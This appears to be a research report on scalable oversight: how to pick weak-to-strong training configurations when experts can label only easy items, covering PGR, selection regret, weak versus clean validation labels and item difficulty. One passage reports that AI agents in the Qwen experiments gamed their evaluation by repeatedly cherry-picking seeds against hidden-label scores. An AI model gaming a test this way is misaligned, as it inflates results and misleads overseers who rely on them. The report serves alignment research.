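# Choosing training configurations for strong models when only easy items have trusted labels

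## What does it mean to choose a configuration on trusted easy items?

Model selection means picking one trained machine learning model from several candidates. The usual method is to compare the candidates on labelled examples not used in training and keep the one that gets the most right. This works as long as those examples resemble the ones the model will be used on. Sometimes they can't, because people can correctly label only simple examples but want to use the model on difficult ones. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about this case in particular because supervisors will face it once models surpass them in knowledge.

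Suppose a small language model marks proposed solutions to maths problems as right or wrong, making many mistakes, and a larger model then trains on those marks. The team training the larger model hopes it will mark more accurately than the small one, since it already knows a good deal of mathematics and mostly needs to learn what the task is. The team also has a few experts who can reliably check the marks on the simpler problems. But on the hardest problems, where the team wants to use the larger model, the experts can't reliably tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one.

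In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study humans supervising superhuman models, in which a small model, the weak supervisor, stands in for the human. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels (fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text). They then had it label new items and trained a larger model, the strong student, on those labels. Across language tasks, chess puzzles and data on which chatbot answers people prefer, the students nearly always did better than their supervisors.

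Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built a setup very close to the maths example. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, supervises the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and one of the tasks is to verify solutions to maths problems. Their coding task also separates easy problems from hard ones, with training problems that range from easy to medium and one of two test sets that ranges from medium-hard to very hard.

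From here on, an easy item is one that the available experts can label with confidence, and a hard item is one that they can't but that the student will have to work on. Experiments need a concrete line between the two. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses MATH, a collection of problems graded by difficulty, and treats levels 1 to 3, with human annotations, as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. In practice the line will be messier, if only because even the best experts know a single narrow area, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* points out.

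### What there is to choose

The team has to make several choices. It chooses a training method, which can have the student simply imitate the weak labels or can add a term that rewards confident predictions even where they contradict the supervisor. It chooses a random seed and the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. It also chooses among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points during training, any of which it could use as the final product.

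Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of the run. It matters more here than in ordinary training. Burns and colleagues found that when the student is much stronger than the supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rises and then falls during the first pass through the data, because it starts to learn the supervisor's errors.

In this report, a configuration is one complete outcome of all these decisions, including the seed and the stopping point, so it is a finished model that needs no retraining. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, uses the word for a set of hyperparameters alone, and trains a new model with the chosen set before the final evaluation. Under the definition used here, two methods, five learning rates, three seeds and ten checkpoints per run already make 300 candidates.

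Choosing a configuration requires three separate sets of data. The student learns from the training set, and the team compares candidates on the validation set. The team uses the test set only after making its final choice, to measure how good the chosen model is. The test set must be separate because the winning candidate has usually been a little lucky on the validation items, so its validation score is too high. In their language experiments, Burns and colleagues used half of each dataset to train the supervisor and had the supervisor label the other half for the student. They decided when to stop training based on accuracy on a held-out validation set, which also had weak labels, and reported accuracy against true labels on the test set.

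In the maths example, the training set consists of the small model's marks, and the validation set consists of the easy problems that the experts vouch for. The validation set will probably be small because annotation costs money, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out in discussing how to choose hyperparameters on human-labelled data. With 200 items and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about two percentage points, so chance partly determines which of two similarly accurate configurations scores higher. The test set should consist of hard problems with correct marks, but nobody can produce those marks.

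This differs a little from the two settings that researchers have mostly studied. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* contrasts its own setting, where humans may provide no supervision on hard tasks, with weak-to-strong generalization, where they may provide unreliable supervision. In the maths example, the model is trained on unreliable labels, and the trusted labels on easy items are used only to choose among the results.

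### How good is the student?

A raw accuracy of 72% could be a triumph or a disappointment, depending on what the supervisor managed and what the student could have managed with better labels. Burns and colleagues therefore place the student on a scale between two other models. At the bottom is the weak supervisor. At the top is the strong ceiling, which is the same strong model after training on true labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance that the student covers:

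PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test items right, the student gets 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

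With the supervisor and the ceiling fixed, PGR is accuracy on another scale, so the candidate with the highest accuracy also has the highest PGR. But when the supervisor scores close to the ceiling, a difference of a few test items can look like a large gain. One point of accuracy is worth 0.05 of PGR in the example, but it would be worth 0.5 if the supervisor had scored 78%. Calculating PGR on hard items also requires the supervisor, candidate and ceiling accuracies on those items, and a good score on easy items does not provide them.

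Choosing well can raise PGR a lot. Two researchers from the Qwen experiments spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about preferred chatbot answers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Wen and colleagues report that a team of AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97 with the same pair of models.

### The selection rule and its regret

Zaveri uses the term "selection rule" for the procedure that turns validation scores into a choice. This section considers the obvious rule, which is to choose the configuration with the highest accuracy on the trusted easy items. The team wants high accuracy on the hard items and uses the easy score as a stand-in, so the question is how much it loses by relying on that score.

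Selection regret measures the loss as the best candidate's accuracy on hard items minus that of the candidate the team chose. Here are three invented candidates. A is a late checkpoint of a run, B is an early checkpoint of the same run, and C comes from a different method.

| Candidate | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| A (late checkpoint) | 94% | 58% |
| B (early checkpoint) | 92% | 66% |
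| C (other method) | 88% | 63% |

The rule selects A. The best candidate on hard items is B, so the regret is 66 − 58 = 8 percentage points. The regret would have been 3 points for C and zero for B, so picking one of the three at random would have given an average regret of 3.7 points. In this case, selecting on the trusted labels did worse than random choice. Random choice is a useful baseline because even a poor rule has a small regret when all the candidates are about equally good.

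Regret also differs from other shortfalls in a deployed model's performance. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026), which studies data that change over time, splits a deployed model's excess error into two parts. Estimation error comes from learning from limited data and is present whatever settings are chosen. Selection error, which corresponds to selection regret, comes from choosing worse settings than the best available. Regret can therefore be zero even when the chosen model is useless, if all 300 candidates are poor on hard problems.

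### Level and order

Validation on easy items can identify the best configuration for hard items without predicting its accuracy on them, as long as the candidates rank in the same order on both. People often object that accuracy falls on hard items. It usually does, but the drop alone is not evidence that the order changes.

Easy-item scores can be poor estimates of hard-item scores and still identify the better candidate. Suppose candidate A scores 95% on easy items and 60% on hard ones, while candidate B scores 90% and 52%. A's easy score overstates its hard score by 35 points, but A is better on both sets, so the rule picks the right candidate and the regret is zero. If the hard scores are instead 89% for A and 90% for B, each candidate's easy score is close to its hard score, but the rule wrongly picks A, with a regret of one point.

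A little algebra shows what matters. Call the drop from a candidate's easy accuracy to its hard accuracy its fall. Then

regret = (fall of the chosen candidate − fall of the best candidate) − (easy accuracy of the chosen candidate − easy accuracy of the best candidate)

In the table above, A leads B by 2 points on easy items but falls by 36 points while B falls by 26, so the regret is 10 − 2 = 8 points. If every candidate fell by the same amount, even 50 points, the rule would choose the best one. The rule fails only when the leader on easy items falls further than a rival by more than its lead over that rival.

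The candidate with the smallest fall is not necessarily the best one. A model that scores 62% on easy items and 58% on hard ones loses only 4 points, but it is still worse than the first A, which gets 60% of the hard items. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) try to find models with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. They also warn that minimizing this gap can favour a run that is less accurate on both.

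The distinction shows up in experiments. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, trained 48 configurations on each of several biological prediction tasks and ranked them twice, by error on validation data and by error on data that stood for deployment. They then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 on tasks about the properties of molecules, including one where they had deliberately made the deployment data unlike the training data. On two protein tasks it was about zero. In one of these, the model chosen by validation had a mean squared error of 22.92 on the deployment data, while the best candidate had 20.58, a regret of 2.34. More or better validation data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because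 the candidates ranked differently on the deployment data.

The AI agents' methods are a rougher example of the opposite case. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method that ranked first on chat data reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up reached 0.75 on maths and made performance worse on coding. The first method's PGR halved between chat and coding, but that method stayed ahead. This is only an illustration, because it compares just two methods and the move was from one subject to another, not from easy items to hard ones.

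To pick among candidate configurations, a team only needs to know which one performs best on the hard items, so the order of the rest doesn't matter. Ranking transfer, where configurations keep the same order from easy to hard items, is enough for this choice. But the team also needs to know the best configuration's level of performance on the hard items if it has to decide whether that configuration is good enough to use.

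### Why experiments can measure regret and users can't

Regret is calculated from two accuracies on hard items, and both require true labels. An experimenter can get these labels by taking items with known answers, hiding the answers during training and selection, and revealing them at the end. The forum post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes much the same procedure, with a weaker language model as a proxy for the human and the true labels held back.

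Once the labels are revealed, the experimenter can also do oracle selection, which means choosing a configuration with true labels from the target distribution. Oracle selection is a benchmark for other selection rules. Nakai and colleagues, for instance, compute the best run on the corrupted images only as a reference. Burns and colleagues stop training at the checkpoint with the best true test accuracy. This yields better students than stopping on weak labels, but they say that it "cheats" (their quotation marks) and is not a valid method.

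True labels can easily influence the choice of configuration even when they are hidden. The agents in the Qwen experiments never saw the true labels, which sat on a remote server, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR computed from those labels each time. Wen and colleagues list repeated cherry-picking of random seeds, which is selection on the hidden labels, among the ways the agents gamed the setup. The search that ended at a PGR of 0.97 therefore had guidance that a team with only easy labels would lack.

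Zaveri points out a subtler leak, which can occur when a rule uses no target labels to pick a configuration but its designer chose the rule after seeing how several rules did on the same targets. To avoid this, Zaveri developed a rule on two image benchmarks using all the outcomes, froze it, and tested it on two others. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution by tuning hyperparameters only on smaller models and eight of their datasets, though they admit to checking results against true labels many times while developing their methods.

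Outside experiments, there are no trusted labels for the hard items to reveal. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) notes that measuring generalization requires true labels, so its evaluations could use only data that humans had labelled reliably. The hard items in such studies are hard for a weak model or a schoolchild, or graded as hard by a textbook, but somebody knew the answers. Regret measured on these items carries over to problems that no available expert can judge only if the ranking of candidate configurations behaves the same way on both.

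## How much does the choice depend on trusted labels?

A team with no trusted labels can still choose a configuration by holding back some of the weak supervisor's labels and keeping the candidate that agrees with them most often. In the maths example, the team would validate on problems that the small model has marked. Those marks take almost no effort to produce, and the problems can be as hard as the ones the team cares about. Trusted labels are therefore worth the experts' time only if they lead to a better choice than the weak labels do.

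Wrong labels do not by themselves spoil the choice. Suppose each mark is either "correct" or "incorrect", and the supervisor gets a random share e of them wrong. A candidate with true accuracy a agrees with the supervisor when both are right or both are wrong, so

expected agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

As long as the supervisor's error rate e is below one half, a candidate's agreement with the supervisor rises with its true accuracy. If the supervisor errs on 30% of items, a candidate with 80% accuracy agrees with it 62% of the time and a candidate with 70% accuracy agrees 58% of the time. The better candidate still leads, but by 4 points instead of 10, so the team needs more items to detect the difference.

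A student trained on the supervisor's labels tends to learn the supervisor's mistakes, which are not random. A student that copied this supervisor perfectly would be only 70% accurate, yet it would score 100% on the weak labels and beat the 80% candidate. Experiments are needed to measure how much this worsens the choice in practice.

### Stopping on true labels and on weak ones

The first measurements for strong students come from Burns and colleagues, who studied when to stop training. They reasoned that with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. It could therefore overfit to the supervisor's errors without seeing any item twice. This is consistent with the early rise and fall in accuracy described in the previous section, which appeared on the language tasks and in reward modelling, where a model learns to predict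 which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students only a little stronger than their supervisors typically kept improving.

The researchers then checked how much they would gain by stopping each run at the checkpoint with the best accuracy on true labels. One point is 0.01 on the PGR scale.

| Task and method | True-label stopping compared with | Approximate gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | last checkpoint | 5 points |
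| Language tasks | last checkpoint | 15 points |
| Language tasks | weak-label stopping | 10 points |
| Language tasks, much stronger students, plain imitation | weak-label stopping | 15 points |
| Language tasks, much stronger students, confidence loss | weak-label stopping | 5 points |

On the language tasks, stopping early based on weak labels was better than not stopping early, but it achieved only about a third of the available gain. In the earlier example of a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, the missing 10 points of PGR would be 2 points of accuracy. An accuracy between 60% and 80% measured on 200 items has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small trusted set might not be enough to identify the best checkpoint either, although comparing checkpoints on the same items cancels some of the noise. The gains in the table are also slightly overstated, because the researchers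 used the same test labels to pick the best checkpoint and measure its accuracy.

The confidence loss in the last row trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's current prediction, rounded to a definite yes or no. The student's prediction gets a weight of up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This reduces the influence of the supervisor's errors, so a badly chosen stopping point does less damage. A better training method can therefore partly replace a trusted validation set.

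The choice of training method can matter more than the choice of when to stop training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain imitation. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, improved results on chess puzzles but not on reward modelling. Weak labels are a poor guide to such choices because the confidence loss lowers the student's agreement with its supervisor even where it raises true accuracy.

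Burns and colleagues count stopping on true labels as cheating because nobody will have such labels for tasks that only a superhuman model can solve. They used true labels while developing their methods, but kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of this process. The stopping rules they used needed no true labels for the student's data. They stopped on weak labels for the language tasks, and trained for a fixed five passes through the data for chess and one for reward modelling.

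The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. Its researchers decided when to stop training by how well the student's scores separated the supervisor's two predicted classes, and they evaluated the student against true labels only on the test set. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. So a team can get some benefit from a strong student without a trusted validation set.

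Picking the best method was harder. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant, and results varied a lot between datasets. The EleutherAI researchers concluded that people supervising superhuman models will need a validation set with a more reliable signal than naive human judgement.

Later theory has also weakened the case for early stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with abundant data, a student beats its supervisor if training stops early enough. Early stopping had been essential in other theoretical work because that work assumed the student trains on the entire population of weakly labelled items. With a finite sample, a student can sometimes beat its supervisor without stopping early.

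### Clean, weak and absent validation labels

Researchers in weakly supervised learning, who train models on cheap, unreliable labels, met the same problem earlier. Many of their methods trained only on weak labels but used clean ones, which people had checked, to choose hyperparameters and the stopping point. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this use of clean labels mattered. They trained the language model RoBERTa on eight English-language datasets with weak labels, many of them from simple rules such as keyword patterns. They used five methods, ranging from plain fine-tuning to COSINE, an elaborate method in which the model repeatedly trains on its own predictions.

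The experiments compared choosing configurations on clean validation labels, choosing them on weak validation labels, and drawing hyperparameters at random. With clean validation labels, every method was more accurate than the weak labels it had trained on. With weak validation labels, the methods barely improved on their training labels and did no better than with random hyperparameters.

That result is much worse than OpenAI's, where weak-label stopping gave a third of the possible gain and the students usually beat their supervisors anyway. One likely reason is that the OpenAI students had learned far more before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that versions of RoBERTa with little pretraining fitted the weak labels faster than the true ones. The standard version, pretrained on about 100 billion words, was better at predicting the true labels early in fine-tuning, before the weak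 labels made it less accurate. A more capable student produces good checkpoints for longer, so a crude stopping rule is more likely to pick one.

Making the choice took little clean data. Gains usually levelled off at around 30 examples per class, or around 200 sentences on tasks of finding names in text. A yes-or-no task such as marking maths solutions would therefore need about 60 items, which a few experts could easily label.

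### Training on the trusted labels instead

Once the experts have labelled those items, the team could also train on them. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the clean validation sets and ignored the weak labels. With the full validation sets, this beat all the weakly supervised methods in almost every case, although those methods had used the same clean labels to choose their configurations. The researchers fixed the hyperparameters in advance and kept the model from the last training step, so they needed no further labels for selection.

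The advantage depended on how many clean labels there were. With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE, which used them for validation, did better than a light form of fine-tuning that changes few of the model's parameters. With ten per class, the fine-tuning did better on three of the four text classification tasks. On one name-finding task, it needed 400 clean sentences to overtake COSINE, only 0.3% as many as the weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

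A team can also use the same trusted labels twice. Zhu and colleagues first trained on weak labels, using the clean ones to choose the configuration, and then continued training on the clean ones. After this second stage, plain fine-tuning matched or beat the elaborate methods. But with 50 clean examples per class, on six of the eight datasets, the whole procedure gained less than 1% over training on the clean labels alone. The team also has no trusted items left to validate the final model, because it has trained on all of them.

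Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Stronger Than You Think* that the datasets were too simple. They reproduced the earlier result on the old benchmarks, where fewer than 200 clean labels matched weak supervision on four of six tasks. They then built harder tasks with more classes, uneven class sizes or specialist content, and wrote better labelling rules. On two of these tasks, training on clean labels alone took more than 1,000 labels to match weak supervision. On a third, finding unfair terms in contracts, a gap of about 5 points remained with 200 clean labels.

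This corrects the claim that a handful of clean labels makes weak supervision pointless. The correction is smaller than it looks because one of the two tasks has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels come to about 13 per class, close to the earlier figure. The new experiments also don't affect the first finding, since Zhang and colleagues still used clean labels to decide when to stop training on weak ones.

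Whether trusted labels are better used for training or for choosing hyperparameters also depends on how much tuning the method needs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, ran a small comparison on images for which each annotator had given a set of possible classes. For many algorithms that need little tuning, adding the clean validation labels to the training data helped more than using them to choose hyperparameters.

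*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats trusted and weak labels for training strong students as competing for one budget. In one of its comparisons, a weak label costs a tenth as much as a high-quality one. This budget leaves out the option of using trusted labels only to choose a training configuration. A team with 200 expert labels could use them all this way and train on none of them.

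### Selection criteria that need no true labels

*Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) reviews selection methods that use no trusted labels. The setting is partial-label learning, where each training item comes with a set of candidate labels that should include the true one. For example, an annotator unsure about a photograph might tick both "cat" and "dog".

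The simplest criterion is the covering rate, the share of validation items for which the model's answer is among the candidate labels. It usually overstates accuracy, because a wrong answer can be in the set too. If every wrong label has the same probability p of getting into the set, and the true label is always there, then

expected covering rate = a + (1 − a)p

where a is again true accuracy. With p = 0.3, models that are 80% and 70% accurate score 86% and 79%. The level is wrong but the order is right, so with enough validation items the criterion picks the more accurate model. As with random errors by a weak supervisor, this guarantee disappears when some wrong labels are more tempting than others.

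A second criterion, approximated accuracy, gives partial credit. When the model's answer is in the candidate set, the credit is the probability the model assigns to that answer divided by the total it assigns to all the candidates. This credit matches true accuracy on average if the model's probabilities are correct and the candidate sets meet a further condition. But those probabilities are often unreliable early in training or when the model is trained with certain losses.

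The 2025 benchmark tested both criteria on ten-class images labelled by paid annotators. For each algorithm, the researchers tried 20 random hyperparameter settings on each of three data splits. They compared the criteria with two kinds of oracle selection, one using true labels to choose among the last checkpoints of each run and the other using them to choose among all checkpoints. The rows below give test accuracy for three of the algorithms. "Pooled" means the candidate set combined the answers of all ten annotators, and "vaguest" means it was the largest set any one annotator gave, which often left out the true label.

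| Algorithm and labels | Covering rate | Approximated accuracy | Oracle, last checkpoint | Oracle, any checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN, pooled | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| PRODEN, vaguest | 75.0% | 68.5% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Forward, vaguest | 70.0% | 43.1% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| MCL-GCE, pooled | 60.6% | 58.3% | 32.3% | 62.3% |

The covering rate did well even though the annotators' mistakes were far from random. With the vaguest labels and the same type of network, it came within three points of the stronger oracle for 23 of the 26 algorithms. Approximated accuracy sometimes failed badly, as it did for Forward. In the last row, choosing among checkpoints with imperfect labels beat using true labels without that choice by 28 points, which shows how much stopping can matter.

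So weak validation labels can be more useful than they were in the 2023 experiments. But this helps little with marking maths solutions, where there are only two possible labels. A candidate set then contains either both labels, which rules nothing out, or just one, which is the same as an ordinary weak label. The covering rate therefore reduces to agreement with the weak supervisor, and it counts any mistakes the student has copied from the supervisor as correct.

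There may be other substitutes for trusted labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that a team that knows what share of its weak labels is wrong can use that share to set some hyperparameters. But the team would still need a way to learn it, and the experts can't check a sample of hard items.

### True labels for the target items

All these comparisons change the labels but keep the kind of item fixed. Burns and colleagues used the test set's true labels to decide when to stop training, and Zhu and colleagues drew their clean validation items from the same distribution as their test items. The results therefore measure the value of trusted labels on the kind of item being tested, whereas the experts in the maths example can supply trusted labels only for easier items.

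Zhu and colleagues found that training on clean labels helped most when a good share of them contradicted the weak labels. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of them agreed. If the weak supervisor gets most of the easy items right, the experts' labels for those items will mostly repeat what the student has already learned.

To select a configuration, the team must validate on either hard items with some wrong labels or easy items with correct ones. On the language tasks, replacing weak labels with true ones raised PGR by about 10 points, which equals 2 points of accuracy when the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If switching from hard to easy items lowers accuracy by more than that, the team would do better to validate on hard items with the small model's unreliable labels.

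## Which items reach the trusted set, and are they easy for models too?

To build a trusted validation set, a team's experts start with a pool of items like those the model will be used on and keep the ones they can vouch for, so the set is not a random sample. Each rule for what to keep removes a different kind of item. If the experts start with 1,000 maths solutions and end with trusted marks for 200, how useful those marks are depends on what the other 800 solutions had in common.

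Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this kind of sifting in *HLE-Verified*, using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. They asked outside specialists to judge every question and answer, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several AI models, and left the final decision to their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions as written and repaired another 1,143. They put the remaining 689, or 28%, in an "uncertain" set because the reviewers could not settle whether they were valid.

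### What each filter removes

Experts who are allowed to abstain will often do so on questions outside their specialism. Some of the uncertain questions in *HLE-Verified* needed knowledge that the reviewers lacked, and the researchers tagged each uncertain question with the expertise needed to settle it. So abstention removes questions from rare specialisms as well as intrinsically difficult ones. Some of the questions from rare specialisms may be easy for a language model, which is trained on text from far more fields than any one expert has studied.

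If items are dropped when two experts disagree, and each expert independently marks a solution correctly with probability p, an item is kept with probability p² + (1 − p)², because the experts can both be right or both be wrong. The mark on a kept item is correct with probability p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Chance that one expert is right | Chance that two experts agree | Chance that the agreed mark is right |
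|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 52% | 69% |
| 20% | 68% | 6% |

The filter removes about half of the solutions that experts can barely judge, but only a tenth of the clear ones. It is weakest against solutions with a flaw that fools four in five experts, which survive more often than the solutions at 60% and nearly always with the wrong mark. Experts who learned from the same textbooks will also share mistakes, so real agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

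Removing ambiguous items discards questions whose answer depends on an unstated assumption or convention. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers could check the result objectively, and sent questions from fields with subjective conventions to the uncertain set. Filtering out ambiguity can therefore leave some subjects with fewer trusted questions. Much of this loss is harmless, since a question without a definite answer can't measure accuracy. But people ask models vague questions, and a validation set without any can't measure how sensibly a configuration handles them.

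Time limits exclude items that take many steps, including ones the experts would eventually get right. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). At four hours each, 200 such problems would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Marking someone else's solution is usually faster than finding one, but long solutions still take longer to mark and have more places where an error could be missed, so a team short of expert time will tend to validate on items with short solutions. A larger budget would let the team include the longer items, unlike those that experts can't judge at all.

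### Easy for experts and hard for everyone else

Experts' accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, depends heavily on their field. Its creators gave the questions to specialists in each question's field and to skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the specialists got 65% right and the others 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

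GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, contains 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Requiring both specialists to be correct is a strict agreement filter, so a team with access to these specialists could count every Diamond question as an easy item, even though the questions are hard for outsiders. An agreed label shows that an item was within reach of the people who labelled it, so a team that recruits better specialists can put harder items into its trusted set.

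Models now answer nearly all of Diamond correctly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The specialists' 65% isn't comparable with these scores because it comes from the full GPQA set, and on Diamond the two specialists scored 100% by construction.

These scores leave little room for comparing strong models. One question is worth half a point, and the standard error of a score near 96% is about 1.4 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is therefore about two questions and could easily be chance. Even a perfect candidate would answer only about seven more questions correctly than GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs *GPQA Diamond* on new models, and its top three scores, which predate GPT-6 Astra, are within one point of each other. With a weaker student at 60% accuracy,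 configurations can differ by many points, although the standard error rises to 3.5 points.

GPT-6 Astra gets about seven Diamond questions wrong, and for some of these the official answer may be the one that is wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models choose the official answer less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. They first removed questions with a tied or invalid leading answer and those that every chatbot-style model in their panel answered identically. They flagged six of the remaining 165 Diamond questions, which is close to the number Astra gets wrong, but they did not have specialists check those six.

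### Measuring what is hard for a model

To find out what models find hard, researchers have borrowed a method from school testing. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and assumes that

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and 27% if it is one unit lower. Given a table of who answered what correctly, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, so nobody has to judge how hard an item looks.

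Under this model, a more able test-taker has a better chance on every item. If the model described training configurations exactly, their true accuracies would rank in the same order on any set of items, and a large enough set of easy items would identify the best configuration. But the set might have to be very large. Two configurations with abilities of 2 and 1 would score 99.3% and 98.2% on items of difficulty −3. With 200 items, that gap is about one standard error. On 200 items of difficulty 1.5, they would score 62% and 38%, a gap of about five standard errors.

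The Rasch model is also a simplification. It leaves out lucky guesses and treats all items as equally good at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. Most importantly for a team with trusted easy items, it puts all items on a single scale of difficulty, and the scale that fits models may not match anyone's idea of what is hard for people.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared difficulty for people with difficulty for models before running experiments on training with easier and harder items. They collected published results on six datasets covering school science, mathematics, professional knowledge and reasoning puzzles, with about 4,350 to 5,870 language models tested on each. They fitted a Rasch model to each dataset to estimate how hard each item was for these models, then sorted the items into ten equal groups from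 easiest to hardest. Newer models not used in the fit also did steadily worse from group to group, so the ranking was not specific to the models used to fit it.

They then correlated these difficulties with human-based measures of difficulty, such as school grade, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question or answer. For one dataset, they also had difficulty ratings from expert annotators. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the items in the same order.

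| Measure and dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|
| Answer length, MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps, GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Reasoning steps, MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length, MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length, MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | −0.28 |

The first two rows show the highest correlations in the study. Most of the others were between -0.3 and 0.3. A third-grade science question about the effect of pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest group, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest group.

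Another high-school-level question in the hardest group is how many people a pollster must survey for a given margin of error. The formula gives 1,536.6, and the options include 1,536 and 1,537. A person who knows to round up would find this easy, but a model could do everything else right and still get the question wrong by rounding down.

These correlations are weaker evidence about expert confidence than they appear. Length, grade and number of steps are proxies for human difficulty, and none of them measures whether a person could answer the question. The MATH comparison used only level 5 problems, the hardest of five levels, so it can't show any contrast between easy and hard problems. A wrong official answer would also make an easy question look extremely hard for models, but Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest groups and found no systematic problem. In GSM8K, for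 example, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the group.

### Filtering out wrong labels also removes hard questions

Across all MATH levels, questions that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak supervisor, Llama 3 8B Instruct, answer each training question ten times. They used the most common answer as the label and the share of attempts that gave it as the confidence. They then trained Llama 3 70B only on labels above a chosen confidence threshold.

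Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate, but it also removed hard questions. The average MATH level fell from 3.48 without a filter to 2.66 when all ten attempts had to agree. The share of counting and probability questions also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31%. So the weak model's attempts agreed less often on problems that people had rated as difficult.

The effect on the student was large. The supervisor scored 23.8% on the test problems, and the same student scored 33.2% when trained on true labels.

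| Attempts that had to agree | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 0.36 |
| 7 of 10 | 34.4% | 1.13 |
| 9 of 10 | 32.6% | 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 22.6% | −0.13 |

The strictest filter produced the cleanest labels, but the student trained on them performed the worst, falling below even its own supervisor. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the loss of difficulty and variety. The filter also left fewer questions to train on, which may be part of the cause.

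The threshold is part of the configuration a team must choose, and the best value varies. When DeepSeek models replaced the Llama pair, a threshold of 30% gave the best student on MATH, with 21.2% accuracy. A threshold of 90% gave 12.0%, below the 16.8% reached without a filter. Shi and colleagues compared thresholds by accuracy on the test problems and left automatic selection to future work. A team could choose the threshold using its trusted set, but if the experts' filters have removed the hard problems from that set too, the team may not see how much a strict threshold lowers accuracy.

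### Four combinations of difficulty

How easy an item is for experts and how easy it is for the model are therefore related but different properties, and together they determine how useful the item is for choosing a training configuration.

| | Easy for the model | Hard for the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for experts** | The label is trusted, but nearly every candidate gets the item right, so it exposes only badly broken runs. | The label is trusted and candidates differ, so the item can separate them. |
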